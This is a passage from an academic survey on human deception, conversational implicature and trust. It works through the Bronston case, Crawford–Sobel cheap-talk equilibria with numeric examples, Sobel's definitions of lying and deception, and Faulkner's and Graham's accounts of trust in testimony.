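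Asher and Lascarides also doubt that relevance can explain why hearers take Bronston to be answering the prosecutor's question. A comment on the question would have been relevant too, so assuming that Bronston was being relevant does not show that he was answering. This affects Stokke's explanation of Thelma, which starts from Relation. The explanation works because Stokke takes a relevant reply to be one that conveys "yes" or "no." It would not be enough to assume that Thelma said something connected with the question. Asher and Lascarides get the stronger assumption from conventions about how stretches of talk fit together. Under one of these, a statement made in response to a question normally counts as an indirect answer, if its meaning allows. Hearers can apply this convention whatever they think of the speaker's motives.

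### When an implicature is safe

If the prosecutor was right about what Bronston implied, the Supreme Court's decision needs explaining. Asher and Lascarides explain it by asking whether Bronston could plausibly deny having committed himself to it. They call an implicature safe if the hearer can reliably treat it as part of the public record. Safety differs from credibility, which is whether the hearer should believe what is on the record, so a liar's plain "no" is perfectly safe but not credible.

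Asher and Lascarides use game theory to test for safety. At first the prosecutor considers only two replies, the remark about the company and an outright refusal to answer. He assigns probability *p* to Bronston being a witness who likes to misdirect. Treating the remark as putting "no" on the record is worth −2 to him if Bronston is that kind of witness and 2 if he isn't, so its expected value is −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 4*p*. Treating the remark as a non-answer is worth 0, so he should treat it as an answer if *p* is below one half. Asher and Lascarides think it usually is, because witnesses want to look polite and trustworthy, and taking the question seriously helps with both.

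The prosecutor then has to consider that Bronston could have given a plain "no" and didn't. A witness who wanted to misdirect would avoid that reply, whereas one who didn't would often give it, so its absence makes misdirection more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* starts at 0.3, that misdirecting witnesses never say a plain "no," and that 70 percent of the others would have said it here. When Bronston says something else, the prosecutor should raise *p* to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), which is about 0.59. Treating the remark as an answer is now worth about −0.35, so he should ask again.

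A smaller shift would have left the implicature safe. If only half of the other witnesses would have said a plain "no," *p* would rise to 0.46. Asher and Lascarides base both the larger shift and their choice of payoffs on intuitions about how witnesses behave. The model shows how the Court's ruling could make sense, but it isn't independent evidence that the ruling was right.

The model does help explain why a small change of wording would have mattered. If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account," he would have been committed to the negative answer. "Only" excludes the alternatives under discussion, and the question had just made Bronston one of them. To understand the sentence as a "no," a hearer needs to assume only that it responds to the question, and she would have to assume that even to interpret the word "no."

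Indirect answers are usually safe when the two parties want the same thing. In another of their examples, a customer asks a box office for two tickets in the dress circle, and the clerk says he can offer two together in the stalls, implying that there are none in the dress circle. Since both of them want the customer to buy tickets, the clerk's only reason to give this answer instead of a plain "no" is that it is more useful, and the customer doesn't need to wonder why he chose it.

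### Sincerity and aligned preferences

Asher and Lascarides also prove a theorem about when Gricean principles hold. They call a conversation "Grice Cooperative" if it meets two conditions. First, the participants normally have the intentions that go with their speech acts, so that someone who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, and someone who asks a question intends to receive a true and informative answer. Second, a participant who believes that the other prefers something normally prefers it too. In such a conversation, Sincerity, Competence and Cooperativity normally hold, along with versions of Sincerity for intentions and preferences. Conversely, a conversation where those principles hold is Grice Cooperative.

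The result depends on further assumptions:

- The participants normally do what best serves their preferences, given what they believe is possible.
- Someone who publicly commits to a claim normally commits to intending that the others accept it.
- What people say normally connects with something said earlier.
- The participants mutually believe these three things.
- A person prefers to believe something exactly when she prefers it to be true, and on reflection she normally prefers to have the beliefs she does have.
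- People who believe that they have a certain intention or preference do have it.

Suppose Ann asserts to Ben that the bridge is open. The proof of Sincerity then runs roughly as follows.

1. Ann intends Ben to believe that the bridge is open, so she prefers that he believe it.
2. Their preferences align, so Ben prefers to believe it.
3. Ben therefore prefers that the bridge be open.
4. By alignment again, Ann prefers that the bridge be open, and so prefers to believe that it is.
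5. Ann normally has the beliefs she prefers to have, so she believes that the bridge is open.

The last two steps are hard to accept because the assumptions about preference and belief together imply that people normally believe whatever they would like to be true. Owen would like Nadia's draft to be good, but he thinks it is weak. If he calls it good to calm her before a presentation, he says something he believes is false, even though their preferences may align completely. Asher and Lascarides can treat him as an exception, since their rules hold only normally, but people who want to comfort each other are often in this position. A more plausible derivation of Sincerity would start from a shared preference that the hearer's beliefs be true. The condition on questions already suggests this approach, because it includes the intention to receive a true answer.

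The converse half of the theorem is also limited, because its proof covers only preferences that speakers have publicly committed to. The proof also assumes that speakers think what they prefer is possible. It doesn't cover a flatterer's unannounced wish to be liked. So the theorem links Gricean principles to aligned preferences only under fairly special conditions. It doesn't show that a speaker's and hearer's preferences must align for the speaker to be understood, since Bronston and the prosecutor had opposed preferences and the prosecutor still drew the implicature.

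### Appearance, attention and linguistic cooperation

Berstler keeps more of Grice's theory than Asher and Lascarides do. On Berstler's account, implicature rests on the assumption that speakers try to appear to be aiming at a cooperative exchange of information. Louise can then ask what Thelma would have to mean to seem to be giving a helpful answer, even if she doesn't believe that Thelma is giving one.

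This also answers an objection that Asher and Lascarides raise against Griceans. A Gricean might say that the woman's remark about Valentino's mononucleosis differs from a random one because it would have been an indirect answer if she had been cooperating. Asher and Lascarides reply that it is hard to see how this hypothetical fact helps to interpret what she said to a man who suspects that she isn't cooperating. On Berstler's account, it helps because she was trying to look cooperative, so what a cooperative speaker would have meant by the remark is good evidence of what she wanted him to take from it. The same reasoning applies to Bronston.

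Thelma's bald-faced lie is a harder case, since she can't hope to look truthful to Louise. But people can keep up an appearance that fools nobody. Kaz and Lucy do this when they trade ritual compliments at their conference, and both understand what is said. Thelma might be doing something similar by acting the part of a sober driver. If nobody has to believe the appearance, however, it is harder to say how keeping it up differs from following the conventions for answering a question, and Berstler's view then comes close to that of Asher and Lascarides.

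Some speakers convey things without even appearing to cooperate. The poet who snapped "Name me six poets" was not pretending to offer the information requested, and the senator's spokesman was barely pretending to. The spokesman's listeners could still tell that he was refusing to answer. Berstler claims to explain many non-cooperative conversations, and that claim can be true even if a few need another explanation.

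In *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Asher and Lascarides, Potts argues that they abandoned the axioms of cooperation too hastily. He thinks linguistic cooperation is essential even when participants' preferences about everything else conflict, and his main examples are indirect answers to direct questions. He also agrees that discourse coherence and shared background information account for much of what hearers add to a speaker's words. Some of this dispute is about terminology, since Bronston cooperated toward what Attardo calls linguistic goals but not toward the prosecutor's goal of finding out about his accounts. Potts's commentary and the later work of Asher and Lascarides both allow for a speaker like him.

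Keiser (2020), in *Language without information exchange*, makes a more radical proposal, which removes cooperation from the foundations of language. Keiser argues that philosophers have wrongly treated language as essentially a tool for cooperative agents to exchange information, when people also use it to manipulate, entertain, bond, harm and perform ceremonies. In all these uses, the speaker directs the hearer's attention to some content. Someone who says that North Korean archaeologists have discovered an ancient unicorn lair may want a laugh or want to be believed, but either way the audience has to think of the lair first. On Keiser's definition, a speaker means something if she intends her audience to attend to it at least partly because they recognize that intention. A bald-faced liar can easily meet this definition. Thelma gets Louise to think about the idea that Thelma hasn't been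 drinking, and through that the idea that she is OK to drive, whether or not Louise believes either.

Keiser mainly wants to explain what gives the expressions of a language their meanings. One advantage claimed for the theory is that it covers single words, since a hearer can attend to a word's meaning but cannot believe a word. The theory does not explain how Louise identifies the thought that Thelma wants her to have. Thelma's sentence could direct Louise's attention to many things, including the price of taxis, and Louise settles on fitness to drive because she has just asked about it. She needs an assumption about how replies relate to questions, even if she doesn't need one about cooperative information exchange.

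In *Keiser on metasemantics*, Schwarz doubts that attention can replace information as the basis of meaning. A parent who calls out that dinner is ready wants the children to believe it and come, and does not much care what conscious experience they have on hearing it. Schwarz also thinks that many other uses of language depend on its use to convey information. It is hard to imagine a community that only told jokes, because understanding a joke requires grasping what would be the case if its sentences were conveying information. The same is plausibly true of lies. But this is a point about a community's general practice, and it doesn't require each speaker to be informative on every occasion. Stokke makes a similar allowance for David Lewis's view that a population speaks a language only if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. Louise and Thelma may need such a convention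 to share English, but Thelma can break it and still be understood.

To be understood, then, Thelma and Bronston had to give replies that a cooperative speaker could have offered as answers. They did not have to share their questioners' purpose or be truthful, and a speaker who hopes to deceive has his own reasons for giving such replies. This answers the objection that speakers who fake cooperation become hard to interpret once their hearers find out, because even if nobody believes a known liar, his hearers can still tell what he wants them to believe.

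Hearers also have reasons to keep working out what a speaker means when they know he is insincere. Stokke suggests that it helps them judge how far to trust him in future, reassess what he has told them before, and recognize what he is trying to do now. Louise learns from a reply she knows to be false that Thelma intends to drive and is willing to lie about it, which gives Louise a reason to take the keys.

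## How much an informed speaker reveals as interests diverge

Louise already knew that Thelma had been drinking, so Thelma's lie could not change her mind about that. Most hearers, though, need information that only the speaker has, and they must decide how much to believe, knowing that the speaker may want to steer them. Economists study this situation with games of cheap talk, in which sending a message does not itself affect anyone's payoff, and messages are neither binding nor verifiable. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) introduced the best-known of these games, the Crawford–Sobel model. The model bears on the premise that a speaker can gain by being less than truthful when interests diverge, and on the objection that this gain shrinks once hearers allow for a slant.

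### The players and what they want

Suppose Nadia has revised her draft and must choose a journal. Owen can judge the draft's merit, but she can't. He is the sender, who knows the facts and sends a message, and she is the receiver, who acts on it. The draft's merit, which economists would call the state, is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and before Owen speaks, Nadia thinks every value is equally likely. Journals are also numbered from 0 to 1, from least to most selective. Nadia wants a journal that matches the draft. If she picks journal *a*, her loss is (*a* − *s*)², so doubling the mismatch quadruples her loss.

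Owen also wants the paper placed well, but he wants her to aim a little higher than it deserves, because a success would reflect well on the department and only she would bear the delay of a rejection. His loss is (*a* − *s* − *b*)², where *b* is his bias, the distance between the journal he wants and the one that is best for her. Both of them know *b*.

Owen would not want a hopeless draft to go to the best journal in the field. His preferences still depend on the facts, so Nadia has a reason to listen to him. Kartik (2003) gives a similar example in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*. A sales agent who forecasts demand wants his manager to set him a slightly lower quota than she would choose, but not one so low that the firm could do without him.

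An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change while the other keeps to theirs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives three conditions for one. Owen's message has to be the best available to him for each possible draft, given how Nadia responds to messages. Her choice of journal has to be the best for her, given what she believes after hearing him. Her beliefs have to follow, by Bayes' rule, from her starting beliefs and his strategy. So Nadia knows how Owen chooses his messages and is uncertain only about the draft's merit. This is a strong assumption, and much of the analysis depends on it.

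### Why Owen cannot tell her everything

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and Nadia at first believes any number Owen gives her. When the draft is worth 0.5, he wants her to choose 0.6, so he says 0.6. Once she knows that he adds 0.1, she subtracts it. But then he does better by adding 0.2, so she has to subtract 0.2, and no amount of exaggeration is stable.

Full revelation is not an equilibrium, whatever Owen's words mean. If his messages revealed the merit of every draft exactly, Nadia would always choose the matching journal. With a draft worth 0.5, Owen could then send the message he would have sent for a draft worth 0.6, and she would choose the journal he prefers. He therefore has a reason to change his strategy. The same argument works for any bias above zero.

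This result requires merit to vary continuously, so that Owen can always shade his report by exactly the amount he wants. In Wolitzky's example, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If a sender with a bias of 3/16 sees 0 but reports 1/4 and is believed, the resulting action is 1/16 from the one he wants, whereas an honest report leaves it 3/16 away. But if the bias is 1/8 or less, even the smallest lie overshoots by at least as much as honesty falls short, so full revelation is an equilibrium. A slightly biased Owen can therefore tell Nadia the whole truth if her question has only a few, well-separated answers.

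### Why he can report only a range

Suppose Owen can get Nadia to choose either of two journals, depending on what he says. He prefers whichever is closer to *s* + *b*, so he wants the lower journal for every draft below some cutoff and the higher one for every draft above it. The drafts that lead to any one journal therefore form an unbroken range, and Nadia can learn only which range her draft falls in.

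The two journals must also be at least 2*b* apart. At the cutoff, Owen is indifferent between them, so the journal he wants lies midway between them, and the cutoff is *b* below this midpoint. When Nadia chooses the lower journal, she believes the draft is no better than the cutoff, so that journal can't be above the cutoff. It is therefore at least *b* below the midpoint, and the higher journal is the same distance above it. Only a limited number of journals this far apart fit between 0 and 1, so there is a limit to how finely Owen can grade the draft for her.

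The lengths of the ranges follow from the same indifference.

1. If Nadia learns only that the draft lies in a certain range, every value in it is equally likely, so her best choice is the midpoint.
2. Take two neighboring ranges, from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z*. She chooses (*x* + *y*)/2 for one and (*y* + *z*)/2 for the other.
3. Owen must be indifferent between these when the draft is worth exactly *y*. If he preferred the higher journal there, he would also prefer it for drafts slightly below *y*, and the boundary would not hold.
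4. So *y* + *b* lies halfway between the two journals, which gives *y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4.
5. Rearranging, *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Owen is always tempted to claim the next range up, and he holds back only because the higher message is vaguer, so a small exaggeration would send the paper much too high. Nadia therefore learns more about poor drafts than about good ones. A biased speaker can be fairly exact only when what he says goes against his bias.

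If there are *N* ranges and the shortest has length *w*, their lengths add up to *Nw* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)), or *Nw* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Every *N* that meets this condition gives an equilibrium, so if four ranges are possible, so are three, two and one. Crawford and Sobel proved a similar result for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in that proof and supplied a correct one.

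### A bias of one tenth

With *b* = 0.1, two ranges are possible because 2 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.4, which is less than 1. Three are not, because 2 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 1.2. The lower range has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and the upper range is 0.4 longer. Owen can therefore tell Nadia only whether the draft is worth less or more than 0.3. She chooses journal 0.15 if it is worth less and journal 0.65 if it is worth more. When the draft is worth exactly 0.3, Owen wants journal 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he is indifferent between them, as he must be at the boundary.

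Nadia's average loss within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each range by how often the draft falls in it gives an overall average of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. If she learned nothing, she would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. Owen reduces her average loss by more than 60 percent by telling her only which of the two ranges the draft falls in.

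The table gives the equilibrium with the most ranges for several sizes of bias.

| Bias *b* | Largest *N* | Shortest range | Longest range | Nadia's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

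When the bias is 0.25 or more, Owen conveys nothing to Nadia, although they still agree that better drafts should go to better journals. Even with a bias of 0.01, he can't convey to her which of any two drafts in the top quarter of the scale is better.

Owen also loses from this. His average loss in any equilibrium is Nadia's plus *b*², so with a bias of 0.1 he loses about 0.041. If he always told her the exact truth and she believed him, he would lose only 0.01. Before reading the draft, he would gladly commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives him no way to do so, and once he has read it he would rather exaggerate. This partly supports the objection that lying benefits the speaker less than it seems to. A hearer who knows the size of the slant removes the speaker's average gain from it, but she cannot recover the information, because the speaker cannot make a precise report believable.

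Nadia would do better if Owen could fool her. If she took his numbers at face value, he would add 0.1 to each and she would aim 0.1 too high, for an average loss of about 0.009 (slightly under 0.01 because the scale stops at 1). That is less than a third of her loss when she is on her guard. But she can't simply decide to believe him, because when she hears a number she knows is inflated, her best response is to lower it. To get the smaller loss, she would have to hand Owen the decision in advance. Wolitzky notes that receivers who can commit in this way can reach outcomes that are impossible under cheap talk.

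### Saying nothing when interests agree

The condition for *N* ranges always holds when *N* is 1, so there is always an equilibrium in which Nadia learns nothing. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Owen says the same thing about every draft, and Nadia ignores him and chooses 0.5. Neither can do better by changing only their own behavior, because Nadia would ignore anything else Owen said, and she can't learn about a draft from a message that is always the same.

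An equilibrium in which talk conveys no information exists even when the bias is zero. Owen and Nadia then want the same journal for every draft, and full revelation is also an equilibrium, but their shared preferences don't guarantee that they will reach it. They also have to expect informative talk from each other. Grice's principle could give them a reason to expect it if they both take the purpose of the exchange to be finding the right journal.

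Babbling is implausible when a more informative equilibrium exists. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the draft is worthless. In the babbling equilibrium Nadia picks 0.5, but Owen wants 0.1. He would rather convince her that the draft is worthless, so that she picks 0. She has little reason to doubt this confession, because his bias runs the other way. In the equilibrium with two ranges she picks 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so he has no wish to confess. Wolitzky reports a proof by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that, in this version of the model, only the equilibrium with the most ranges leaves the sender with no wish to confess that a draft is worthless. Kartik reaches the same equilibrium by giving the sender a small penalty for misreporting and letting it shrink towards zero.

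### Informative lies and harmful truths

The model so far specifies which drafts lead Owen to send which message, but not what the messages mean, so we cannot use it alone to determine whether he is truthful. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) gives the messages meaning by assuming that the players share a language, in which each set of states has a message that means "the state is in this set." A message is true if the actual state is in the set and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the actual state. On this definition, whether Owen lies depends only on what he says and what he knows, not on what he intends or how Nadia interprets it.

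Sobel then shows that a sender can produce any outcome of the Crawford–Sobel model honestly. With a bias of 0.1, Owen truthfully says either "between 0 and 0.3" or "between 0.3 and 1". The sender can also produce any informative outcome dishonestly. Suppose Owen swaps the two sentences, and Nadia knows that he does. Everything he says is now a lie, but it is just as informative. She chooses the same journals as before, and neither of them gains or loses.

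Steady exaggeration need not mislead listeners who expect it. Sobel describes joint work with Kartik on a version of the model in which better states never lead to lower messages. After they rule out strategies that the players have no good reason to use, only the highest messages remain in use. If a message's accepted meaning is the state it names, every sender overstates and every receiver corrects for it. Letters of recommendation are a familiar example. If a department uses "good" to mean weak, a newcomer who takes the word literally could be badly misinformed.

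A truthful answer can also harm the hearer more than a lie. Suppose the draft is worth 0.35 and Owen truthfully says "between 0.3 and 1." Nadia chooses 0.65, which is 0.30 too high. If he had lied and said "between 0 and 0.3," she would have chosen 0.15, which is 0.20 too low. The honest answer leaves her further from the true value than the lie would for every draft worth between 0.3 and 0.4. Sobel calls a message damaging when another message would have led the receiver to a better action. Nadia knows that some of Owen's answers will be damaging in this sense, but she still prefers to listen to him because she would do worse on average if she ignored him.

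Sobel defines a message as deceptive, roughly, if some other message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. Owen's honest answer about the draft worth 0.35 is not deceptive by this definition, because it leaves Nadia with a vague but true belief, while the alternative would have convinced her that the draft was worth less than 0.3. More generally, a sender can reach every outcome of the Crawford–Sobel model without deceiving anyone, so Nadia loses information there because the messages are vague, and she need not believe anything false.

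The receiver fares worse in other games. One of Sobel's examples has only two states, which we can call a weak and a strong job candidate. The referee always calls the strong candidate strong, and sometimes calls the weak one strong too. An employer who hears "strong" knows that the referee might be lying and adjusts the odds correctly. But when the candidate is weak, "strong" is a lie, and it is also deceptive, because "weak" would have told her the truth. Equilibrium therefore protects receivers from being fooled only in a limited sense, since their beliefs are right on average but can be wrong in a particular case.

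Even this protection depends on Nadia knowing the referee's strategy. Sobel discusses a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver cannot tell whether the sender is biased or shares her interests. Because some senders are unbiased, every sender's messages are more believable, which gives biased senders more room to deceive. If Nadia wrongly thought Owen had no bias, she would take his inflated numbers for his real opinion, as she did in the earlier case of flattery.

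### Which messages deserve belief

Grice's hearers start with what the words mean and infer what the speaker means from there. In a pure cheap-talk game, words get their meaning only from how players use them in equilibrium. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) uses a guessing game to show why this account is incomplete. A judge flips a coin that only Alice can see. Bob wins if he guesses how it landed, and Alice wins if he doesn't. If she says it landed heads, he should ignore her, because their interests are directly opposed. In a second version, the judge sometimes declares "share time" to Alice instead of flipping the coin, and both players win if Bob guesses this. If Alice says it's share time, Bob should believe her.

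The reason is obvious to anyone who speaks English, but it doesn't come from the payoffs. In another equilibrium, Alice says "heads" when she means that it's share time, and Bob understands her. To explain why people would not play that equilibrium, Franke and colleagues suppose that players start from a message's literal meaning and then ask whether the speaker's motives give them a reason to depart from it.

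They place Robert Stalnaker's paper *Saying and Meaning, Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2006) in this family of models, and Stalnaker explicitly links it to Grice's account of meaning. Grice's account requires Nadia to recognize that Owen wants her to believe something, but this gives her a reason to believe it only if he would not want her to believe it were it false. Stalnaker's test is roughly that a message is credible if the speaker would want the hearer to believe it only when it is true. "It's share time" passes this test, but "I saw heads" fails, as does "the draft is worth 0.6", because a biased Owen wants Nadia to think that of a draft worth 0.5. Asher and Lascarides connected Gricean principles to preferences that align throughout a conversation, whereas Stalnaker's test requires preferences to align only over the message in question.

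The test is less reliable than it looks. Suppose Owen and Nadia are in the equilibrium with two ranges and he unexpectedly says, "It's worth more than 0.63." If she believed him, she would choose about 0.82 instead of 0.65. He prefers 0.82 exactly when the draft is worth more than 0.63, so the claim seems to pass. But if Nadia now expects him to say this about every such draft, she will take his old message, "between 0.3 and 1," to mean between 0.3 and 0.63, and respond to it with about 0.47. If the draft is worth 0.6, Owen wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.82 than to 0.47, so he makes the new claim even though it is false. Kartik notes that tests of this kind, which go back to the economist Joseph Farrell, usually rule out every equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel model.

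### When the speaker cannot lie

Game theorists who model Grice usually assume these difficulties away. Franke and colleagues explain that such models typically represent cooperation by giving speaker and hearer the same payoffs. Chatain, in *Gricean equilibria in a general signaling game*, observes that modelers also tend to treat the maxim of Quality as a limit on the moves a speaker can make. The speaker is then truthful because he has no way to lie, so these models can't be used to show that truthfulness follows from cooperation.

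A ban on lying can lead a speaker to reveal what he knows even when his interests conflict with the listener's. Suppose a seller wants the buyer to think as highly of a product as possible, and can be vague about its quality but cannot lie. A seller with the best product says so, since nobody else can. If a seller with the second-best product says "one of the top two", the buyer infers that it is the second. The same reasoning applies down the scale, so the buyer can infer every seller's quality. Franke and colleagues find that the argument has to be modified when the buyer chooses among a few separate interpretations instead of a continuous range of quantities to buy. Among other things, they add a small chance that she takes vague words at face value, which gives a good seller a reason to be specific.

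This reasoning explains inferences that Grice's account handles badly. An applicant for a job in Portugal is asked whether he speaks Portuguese and answers, "My wife does." The interviewers conclude that he doesn't. He would much rather they didn't conclude this, so it is hard to explain the inference by a shared purpose. They draw it because he would have claimed the skill if he truthfully could. The inference depends on the rule against lying, and a seller or an applicant who was free to lie would reveal far less.

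A truthful speaker can still mislead. For example, Michael, who claims to be on a diet, has eaten all of Robert's cookies and admits to having eaten "some." Robert would normally take this to mean that Michael had left some for others. But Michael doesn't want to admit to eating them all, so he would say "some" whether or not any were left, and Robert should not conclude anything about how many remain. To realize this, Robert has to notice the usual implicature and then ask whether Michael would have wanted to give the stronger answer if it were true. Franke and colleagues think this requires a more sophisticated hearer than ordinary implicature does.

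They therefore separate what is relevant to the speaker's goals from what is relevant to the hearer's, and argue that hearers need to consider the speaker's goals first. In their account, the two usually coincide because speakers want status. A group respects people who give useful information, and hearers can take their questions elsewhere, so a speaker who wants to keep an audience has to be truthful and to the point. Franke and colleagues expect this pressure to fail when the speaker has more to gain by concealing something. Their evidence for the account is fairly indirect and draws on comparisons with how certain birds compete to stand guard. Still, it is a plausible explanation of why a bias might be small, which the Crawford–Sobel model does not explain.

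### Where the simple rule breaks down

In the Crawford–Sobel model, closer interests always allow more information. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, looked for the same pattern in a much more varied set of games. Each game had three equally likely states, three signals and three actions, and a computer picked the payoffs at random, separately for sender and receiver. They scored common interest by how similarly the two players ranked the actions in each state, from 0 if the rankings were opposite in every state to 1 if they were identical. They took 1,500 games at each level and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's actions varied with the state, which can happen only if signals carry information and the receiver uses it.

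The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, so the simple rule holds as a tendency. But a few games had informative equilibria even though the players ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. In one example, the receiver's actions carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

That example works because rankings don't show how strongly the players prefer one action to another. In state 1, each player has a favorite action that gives that player 6 and the other nothing, but a compromise gives both of them 5. The receiver would take her own favorite if she were sure of the state, but the sender also gives the same signal half of the time in state 2, where that action would give her nothing. Because the signal is ambiguous, she chooses the compromise, which is worth about 4.7 to her on average, over her favorite,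 which is worth only 4.

These equilibria are rare, and this one is fragile, since one of the players could switch to behavior that destroys the information without being worse off. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim to have found any in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. They also note that their search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher. Even full agreement between the players did not always produce informative signals, because in roughly one in nine of those games the same action was best in every state and the receiver had no need to listen.

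Senders in such games often blur some distinctions and preserve others, much as Owen does with his ranges. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a game with three states, in one of which the players agree about what to do. In each of the other two, the receiver's best action gives the receiver 10 and the sender only 2, while a single safe action gives the receiver 8 and the sender 10 in both. So the sender truthfully reports whether the state is one of those two, but not which one. The paper treats this as a case of partial common interest, and the receiver does quite well.

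Conflict over one matter can also leave room for honesty about another. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and wants the buyer to take either one. If there were only one product, the seller would praise it whatever its quality, and the buyer would learn nothing. With two, he doesn't mind which she buys, so he can credibly tell her which is better. If each product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, his advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. However, the seller has no positive reason to tell the truth here, so even a slight preference for selling one of the products might determine what he said.

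Probably no simple formula covers all these cases. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether a receiver can do better than by ignoring the sender is NP-hard. This means that no efficient method exists for every game unless a large class of notoriously difficult problems also has one. The result concerns the hardest games, with many states and actions, and the game in an ordinary conversation may be much easier.

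Advisers also tend to meet the people they advise more than once. If the truth about each draft eventually came out, Nadia could threaten never to listen to Owen again after a single lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, argue that this threat is not credible, because carrying it out would hurt her as well, and after a lie both of them would prefer to make up. Once the players can renegotiate, no equilibrium gives the receiver close to her ideal outcome. A compromise can survive, in which a draft worth 0.5 might go to a journal at 0.54. Owen might truthfully report 0.5, and Nadia might aim slightly high to keep him willing to talk. Or he might say 0.54, and she might act as though she believed him, even though she knew he had exaggerated.

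## Why people often tell the truth when they could gain by not doing so

A nervous buyer asks a salesman about a used car, and the salesman says that it has had one previous owner, an old lady. The reply is relevant and brief, and if true, it is what the buyer wanted to know. But a salesman trying to get rid of a wreck might say the same thing. Faulkner (2008), in *Cooperation and trust in conversational exchanges*, uses this case to ask why the buyer should presume that the salesman is cooperating. The buyer wants information, while the salesman wants to influence what the buyer does. Under the Cooperative Principle, what each should contribute depends on a purpose they share, but the buyer can't tell whether they share one.

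### When it is reasonable to believe a salesman

Faulkner derives what he calls the Acceptance Dilemma from two assumptions. The first is that people in a conversation act only on their own wants, which can include generous ones, so the salesman need not be selfish. The second is that the buyer does not know what the salesman wants, all things considered, and so cannot estimate the chance that the reply is false. Faulkner concludes that if a false belief would leave the buyer worse off than ignorance, because he would buy a wreck, his only rational choice is to reject what the salesman says, even though he needs the information.

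That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. How cautious a hearer should be depends partly on how much he would lose by not knowing. A walker who reaches a fork with no idea which way to go may lose little by following a stranger's directions. But the buyer can look at another car instead, so he does face the dilemma.

He can escape it by learning about the salesman's motives, which Faulkner takes to be Grice's own solution. The philosopher Bernard Williams listed four general motives for cooperating: fear of sanctions, self-interest in the particular case, valuing cooperation, and valuing friendly relations. A patient may believe a doctor partly because doctors can lose their licenses. On this approach, believing a speaker is a prediction that evidence can justify, like expecting the milkman at his usual hour.

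Faulkner objects that a speaker can be predictable in this way without caring whether the hearer learns anything. In an example from Williams, a man tells a woman "Someone has been opening your mail" when he opened it himself. Nobody can accuse him of lying, but he has misled her about who opened it, which is what she most needs to know. A speaker who worries only about being caught in a falsehood has no reason to avoid misleading people like this.

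Faulkner's preferred solution rejects the assumption that people act only on their own wants. He distinguishes prediction from what he calls affective trust. A buyer who trusts the salesman in this sense depends on him for the truth and expects him to treat that dependence as a reason to tell it. If the salesman lies, the buyer will feel betrayed as well as surprised. A salesman who values the relationship in the same way will tell the truth because the buyer needs it, not to get something else he wants. Faulkner compares him to a team member who does his part because the team needs it.

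A hearer can decide to trust in this way without first collecting evidence. Faulkner argues that the decision supports itself, because to trust someone is to presume that he is trustworthy, and that presumption is a reason to accept what he says. He grants that evidence can defeat the presumption, and that the reason is a good one only if the speaker sees the relationship as the hearer does. He mentions buying a used car as a case where self-interest can be too obvious to ignore. Affective trust therefore helps explain why some speakers are truthful, but it does little to help a hearer recognize which ones are.

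### Norms that speakers carry with them

In his later book *Knowledge on Trust*, Faulkner explained trust through social norms. Graham argues in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* (2012) that this makes the hearer's trust much less important. He defines a social norm as a pattern of behavior that people approve of and that persists partly because they approve of it. People can also internalize a norm, following it for its own sake and feeling guilty when they break it. A speaker who has internalized the norm of telling the truth informatively already wants the hearer to learn the truth. The hearer doesn't have to motivate the speaker by trusting him, just as small children don't have to show their parents that they expect to be looked after.

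Graham supports the idea with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $100, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. If people cared only about money, the proposer would offer $1 and the responder would take it. But in many cultures proposers offer closer to $40, and responders often reject much smaller offers. A standard explanation is that both players have internalized norms of fair division. The game shows that such norms can outweigh the desire for money, though it does not show that people have a similar norm about truth.

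Graham says that if most people are honest, hearers need no special reason to believe each speaker, as long as they can answer any particular grounds for doubt. This is plausible when someone asks for directions to the station. But the car buyer has particular grounds to doubt the seller, and knowing that most people are honest only partly removes them.

Hawley (2012), in *The Trust Game and the Testimony Game*, criticizes the comparison that opens Faulkner's book. In the Trust Game, an experimenter gives one player £10 and quadruples whatever she passes to a stranger. If she passes £4, the stranger receives £16 and may return some of it or none. Faulkner compares her to a hearer, who gives up the safety of staying neutral when she believes a speaker and hopes that he will tell her the truth in return.

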